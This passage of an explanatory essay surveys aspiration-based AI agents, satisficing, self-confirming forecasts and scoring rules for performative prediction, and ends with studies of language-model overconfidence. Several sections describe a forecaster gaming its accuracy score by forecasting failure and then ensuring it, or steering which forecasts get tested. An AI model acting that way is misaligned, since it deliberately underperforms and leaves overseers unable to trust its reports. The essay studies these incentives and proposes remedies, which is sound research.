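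*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The target is a region of acceptable averages instead of a single number, and the agent shifts and shrinks this region at every step to keep it feasible. The method applies to finite tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation.

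This differs from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting anything that is good enough. A satisficer that wants at least 2.5 apples can still buy as many as possible. Dima and colleagues' agent may start with such an open-ended target, but its targets can shrink, so it may later aim for less than the maximum.

### What a wrong forecast does to such an agent

The guarantee depends on the robot's forecast of the feasible range. Suppose the bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, but the robot thinks the chance is only one third. It then expects the bus trip to bring between one and two apples on average. If the user asks for an average of 1.5, the robot will aim for 4.5 apples whenever it reaches the market, and will bring back three on average, twice the target. If the robot instead wrongly believes that the market sells only three apples per customer, it will think a target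 of five is impossible and settle for three.

Heitzig and an intern ran into the first of these problems when they tried to get agents to learn the ranges from experience. They adapted Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

The simplest aspiration-based agent aims, at every step, for a fixed fraction of the way from its worst action to its best. If actions affect only the immediate reward, the agent's total is the same fraction of the way from the lowest possible total to the highest. This no longer holds when actions also affect later options. In one small example with totals from 0 to 20, aiming halfway at each step gives an average of 5 instead of 10. A designer therefore can't tell in advance what total a given fraction will produce.

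The next version of the agent passed a target forward by rescaling it. This agent had to learn the value of its own behaviour and the upper and lower limits at the same time, and its early estimates were too low. In a task with repeated choices between a few options, it took the best actions at the start of each episode whatever its target was, because its low estimates implied that it needed them to reach the target. It overshot, and later in training it learned to avoid rewards near the end of an episode to bring the total back down.

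Subtracting past rewards from the target was more reliable in these experiments, though it lacks the guarantee. Learning the upper and lower limits separately helped. Rescaling matched subtraction in two simple tasks after a million training steps, but not after 100,000. This version still did poorly on a small grid where the agent had to find an exit.

An ordinary Q-learner can underestimate all its rewards and still behave perfectly if it ranks its actions correctly, but an agent that rescales a target needs accurate reward estimates. Dima and colleagues say preliminary experiments suggest that learning is viable with only one quantity, but so far the evidence supports this only for very simple tasks.

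None of these errors is strategic. The robot gains nothing by underrating the bus, because the user sets the target and the robot receives no reward for exceeding it.

### If the target follows the forecast

Suppose the robot sets its own target, equal to the number of apples it expects to bring home. Because it is guaranteed to meet any target between zero and six on average, any forecast in that range will come true. If it expects one apple, it will average one, and its experience will never give it a reason to expect more, even though it could average six.

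In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) require aspirations to match the long-run average payoffs they lead to. This requirement is similar to personal equilibrium, but for the robot it rules out nothing feasible.

An agent that searches has fewer self-confirming forecasts. Suppose it looks at options worth 3, 5 and 8, always in that order, and stops at the first one that meets its aspiration:

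| Aspiration | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | 3 |
| Above 3, up to 5 | 5 |
| Above 5, up to 8 | 8 |
| Above 8 | Nothing |

If the agent's aspiration equals its forecast, then forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 are all correct. A forecast of 4 is wrong because it leads the agent to 5. The shoe shopper needed gain–loss utility to have several self-confirming expectations. This agent has no feelings of gain or loss, and its low forecast comes true because it stops looking once it finds an option that meets the forecast.

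Low forecasts come true in the original example because the agent always meets the poor options first. If the agent meets the options in random order, an aspiration of 3 brings an average result of 5.33, an aspiration of 5 brings 6.5, and anything above 5 up to 8 brings 8. Only a forecast of 8 then equals the average result it produces.

An agent that could compare all the self-confirming forecasts in advance would choose 8, just as a shopper who follows a preferred personal equilibrium picks the best plan. But to do this, the agent would already have to know about the option worth 8, in which case it wouldn't need to search.

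### When aspirations settle and when they climb

An agent without that knowledge can learn its forecast from results. A common rule is

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(y − a(t))

where a(t) is the aspiration in round t, y is the result, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the aspiration adjusts. Applied repeatedly, the rule gives a weighted average of past results, with recent ones counting most. That is also a simple forecast of the next result, so an aspiration that follows this rule follows a forecast.

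Suppose the agent searches through options worth 3, 5 and 8 in that order every round. It never accepts less than its aspiration a(t), so the aspiration never falls as long as some option meets it. But the aspiration rises only to the value of the option the agent keeps accepting. An agent that starts at 2 settles at 3, one that starts at 4 settles at 5, and one that starts at 6 settles at 8.

If the agent starts at 10, nothing satisfies it. It gets 0 and lowers its aspiration, and where it ends up depends on α:

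| α | Aspirations after the initial 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9, 8.1, 7.29, 7.36, … | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5, 5, … | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1, 2.8, 2.98, … | 3 |

Luck can also move the agent from one level to another. If it has settled at 3 and that option pays 4 once, its aspiration rises above 3. It rejects the option next time, finds the 5 and stays there. Bad luck can move it down if α is large. Suppose an agent has settled at 8 and receives 4 once. With α = 0.1, its aspiration falls to 7.6 and recovers, but with α = 0.8 it falls to 4.8, and the agent accepts 5 from then on.

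Slow adjustment also helps when two such agents interact. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied pairs of players who may switch actions when their payoff falls below their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They proved that both players eventually cooperate most of the time if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shift at random with a small enough probability.

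An example makes this less surprising. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Two players who expect 1 can go on defecting indefinitely. If a random shift makes one of them want more, that player tries something else. The pair may then reach cooperation and come to expect 3. If one player later defects, the other soon does too, and both get 1. When aspirations adjust slowly, both still want about 3, so they keep switching until they cooperate again.

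In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) built an artificial agent on this model. It repeats an action that met its aspiration, picks an action at random otherwise, and updates its aspiration by the rule above. When such agents play each other, the results can depend on their initial aspirations, and high initial aspirations help them reach good outcomes. Crandall and Goodrich's improved version learns when to shift its aspiration towards parts of the game with high payoffs. This largely removes the dependence on initial aspirations, and they prove that it also protects the agent from doing much worse than the best payoff it can guarantee itself with a single action.

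### Why a forecast isn't ambitious enough

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, explain why an aspiration should be ambitious as well as realistic. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Its aspiration is realistic if it moves towards the best average the agent has seen so far. An agent that is only realistic may settle on a poor option early and never leave it. An agent that is ambitious but never adjusts its aspiration finds every option about equally disappointing and chooses almost at random.

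Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if an agent keeps raising its aspiration above the best average payoff it has had so far, but does so more and more rarely, it will choose the best options almost all the time in the long run, wherever its aspiration started. A high initial aspiration can also work, but how high it must be depends on payoffs the agent doesn't know. They conclude that continuing to raise the aspiration is more important than starting with a high one.

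In the search example, an agent stuck at 3 would find the 5 if its aspiration rose briefly to 3.5, and would later find the 8 if its aspiration rose to 5.5. If its aspiration rose to 8.5, the agent would waste a round or two, but with a small α it would return to 8. During these rises, the agent aims for more than it has evidence it can get, so its aspiration and its forecast have to differ at least some of the time.

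*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000) shows that adjusting an aspiration towards actual payoffs can keep an agent from being dissatisfied with even its best option. But when payoffs are random, the adjustment also makes the agent depart persistently from the best choice, because a good option sometimes yields less than the aspiration, and the agent then moves away from it.

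Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) tested a more careful kind of adjustment in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. In 1,000 simulations, an agent chose repeatedly among eight options that each gave a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. An agent with a fixed aspiration of 1, which no option could meet on average, never stopped exploring, and its losses relative to always choosing the best option grew steadily. An agent that lowered its aspiration in response to evidence had much smaller losses.

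The adjustment rule keeps the aspiration above the best average so far by a margin that shrinks as the evidence against the other options grows. Suppose the better of two options has averaged a reward of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If the agent has tried the worse option 5 times, its aspiration is about 0.95, and after 20 tries it is about 0.80. Each adjustment starts from the original aspiration and uses all the data, so the agent can raise its aspiration again if an early run of bad luck made it too low. The proof that losses stay bounded applies to a fixed aspiration between the averages of the two best options, not to the adjusted one.

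The same model shows why an aspiration shouldn't feed back into a forecast. The agent's estimate for each option is a weighted average of the aspiration and the option's past results, and the results count less as the option's share of all choices falls. In a simulation with an aspiration of 0.6, the agent abandoned an option that paid 0.2 on average. Its estimate for that option then drifted back up to 0.6, although the agent had learned nothing new about the option. The higher estimate is useful for deciding what to try again, but it is a bad forecast of what the option will pay.

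### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

If the aspiration follows the forecast, designers might want a separate forecaster that takes no actions and is rewarded only for accuracy. SatisfIA similarly separates an agent's world model from the decision rule that uses it to choose actions. Training cannot change that rule.

Designers can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. For example, suppose a forecaster reports a chance q for an event whose true chance is p, and pays a penalty equal to its squared error. Its average penalty is

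(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can remove the first part of its expected loss, (q − p)², by reporting q = p. If it can't influence the event, the second part, p(1 − p), doesn't affect what it reports. If it can, it also lowers its loss by making the event more predictable, as the performatively optimal model does. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time and says so has an expected loss of 0.24. If it forecasts certain failure and then makes sure to fail, its loss is zero.

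Removing the forecaster's ability to act doesn't solve this when its forecast sets the agent's aspiration. Suppose the option worth 8 in the search example actually pays 6 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent knows only the average when deciding whether to stop. Forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 are all honest, but 3 and 5 have no error, while 8 has an average squared error of 4. A forecaster that gets credit for its influence will therefore avoid 8 and give an accurate forecast that leaves the agent worse off.

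Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster would believe after making it. They design scoring rules for yes-or-no events that bring the best report as close as they like to an honest one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible in general when there are more than two outcomes.

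A forecaster might also learn to use its influence even when its designers have tried to make it short-sighted. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They gave learning systems an option that lowered their immediate reward but improved the situation they would face next. A system that maximizes only immediate reward should not take this option, but an outer layer of training, which copied the more successful systems, could teach them to take it. One remedy was to keep moving the systems between environments, so that a system did not benefit from the changes it had made.

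### Removing the reward for predictability

Designers can instead change what the score measures. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring a forecast by an estimate of its distance from the true probabilities, leaving out how unpredictable the outcome is. With squared errors, one way to do this for an average is to run the task twice, independently and with the same forecast, and set the penalty to

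(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

where q is now the forecast average and y₁ and y₂ are the two results. The average penalty is the squared distance between q and the true average. For the option that pays 6 or 10, a forecast of 8 gives a penalty of 4 half the time and −4 the other half, which averages zero. The forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer 3 or 5 to 8. It has no reason to prefer 8 either, so someone still has to choose among the honest forecasts.

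The paper also proposes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen given some fact that stops the forecast from affecting the outcome. Here, the forecaster could predict what the agent would get with each possible aspiration. Its predictions would be 3, 5 and 8 whatever the agent later did, and the agent or its designers could pick the aspiration with the best result.

But then the forecaster might influence which of its forecasts the agent tests. If it wrongly forecasts that an aspiration of 8 would bring nothing, the agent won't try 8, and nobody will discover the mistake. The agent could guard against this by sometimes trying each aspiration at random. If it tries an aspiration with probability π and divides the penalty for that forecast by π, every forecast contributes its full error to the average penalty, however rarely the agent tries that aspiration. The forecaster then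 can't lower its average penalty by steering the agent. These occasional trials would also keep the agent from getting stuck at 3, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rises in aspiration do. But they can make learning slow and noisy, because the penalty for an aspiration tried only 1 percent of the time is multiplied by 100.

Giving the forecaster no credit for its influence, as in Farquhar and colleagues' method, avoids these large penalties but could leave the forecast at 3.

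### How well language models forecast their own success

Current language models seem to overestimate their chances of success, whereas an agent that lowers its forecasts would underestimate them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After failing, some models lowered their forecasts and made better decisions about which tasks to accept, but others did not.

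*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar bias in agents' forecasts before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent chance of success. Forecasts made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, even though the agents knew less before starting. Asking the agents to look for bugs in their work gave the most realistic estimates. Models newer than the ones in these studies may do better.

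If such a model used its forecast as its aspiration, it would start out too ambitious. In the search example, this is harmless if the agent adjusts slowly, and it could help the agent find the best option. If the model didn't learn from failure, it would be more like Shinriki and colleagues' fixed-aspiration agent, which never stopped exploring. Neither study rewarded models for beating their own forecasts, so the overconfidence is not evidence that models would resist an incentive to forecast low.

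No published study seems to have tested an AI agent whose aspiration follows its own explicit forecast. Crandall and Goodrich's agent comes closest, since its average of past payoffs works as a forecast, but it doesn't report that average as a prediction and isn't rewarded for accuracy. A basic test would be to give otherwise identical agents different initial forecasts and the same tasks, then check whether their results continued to differ.
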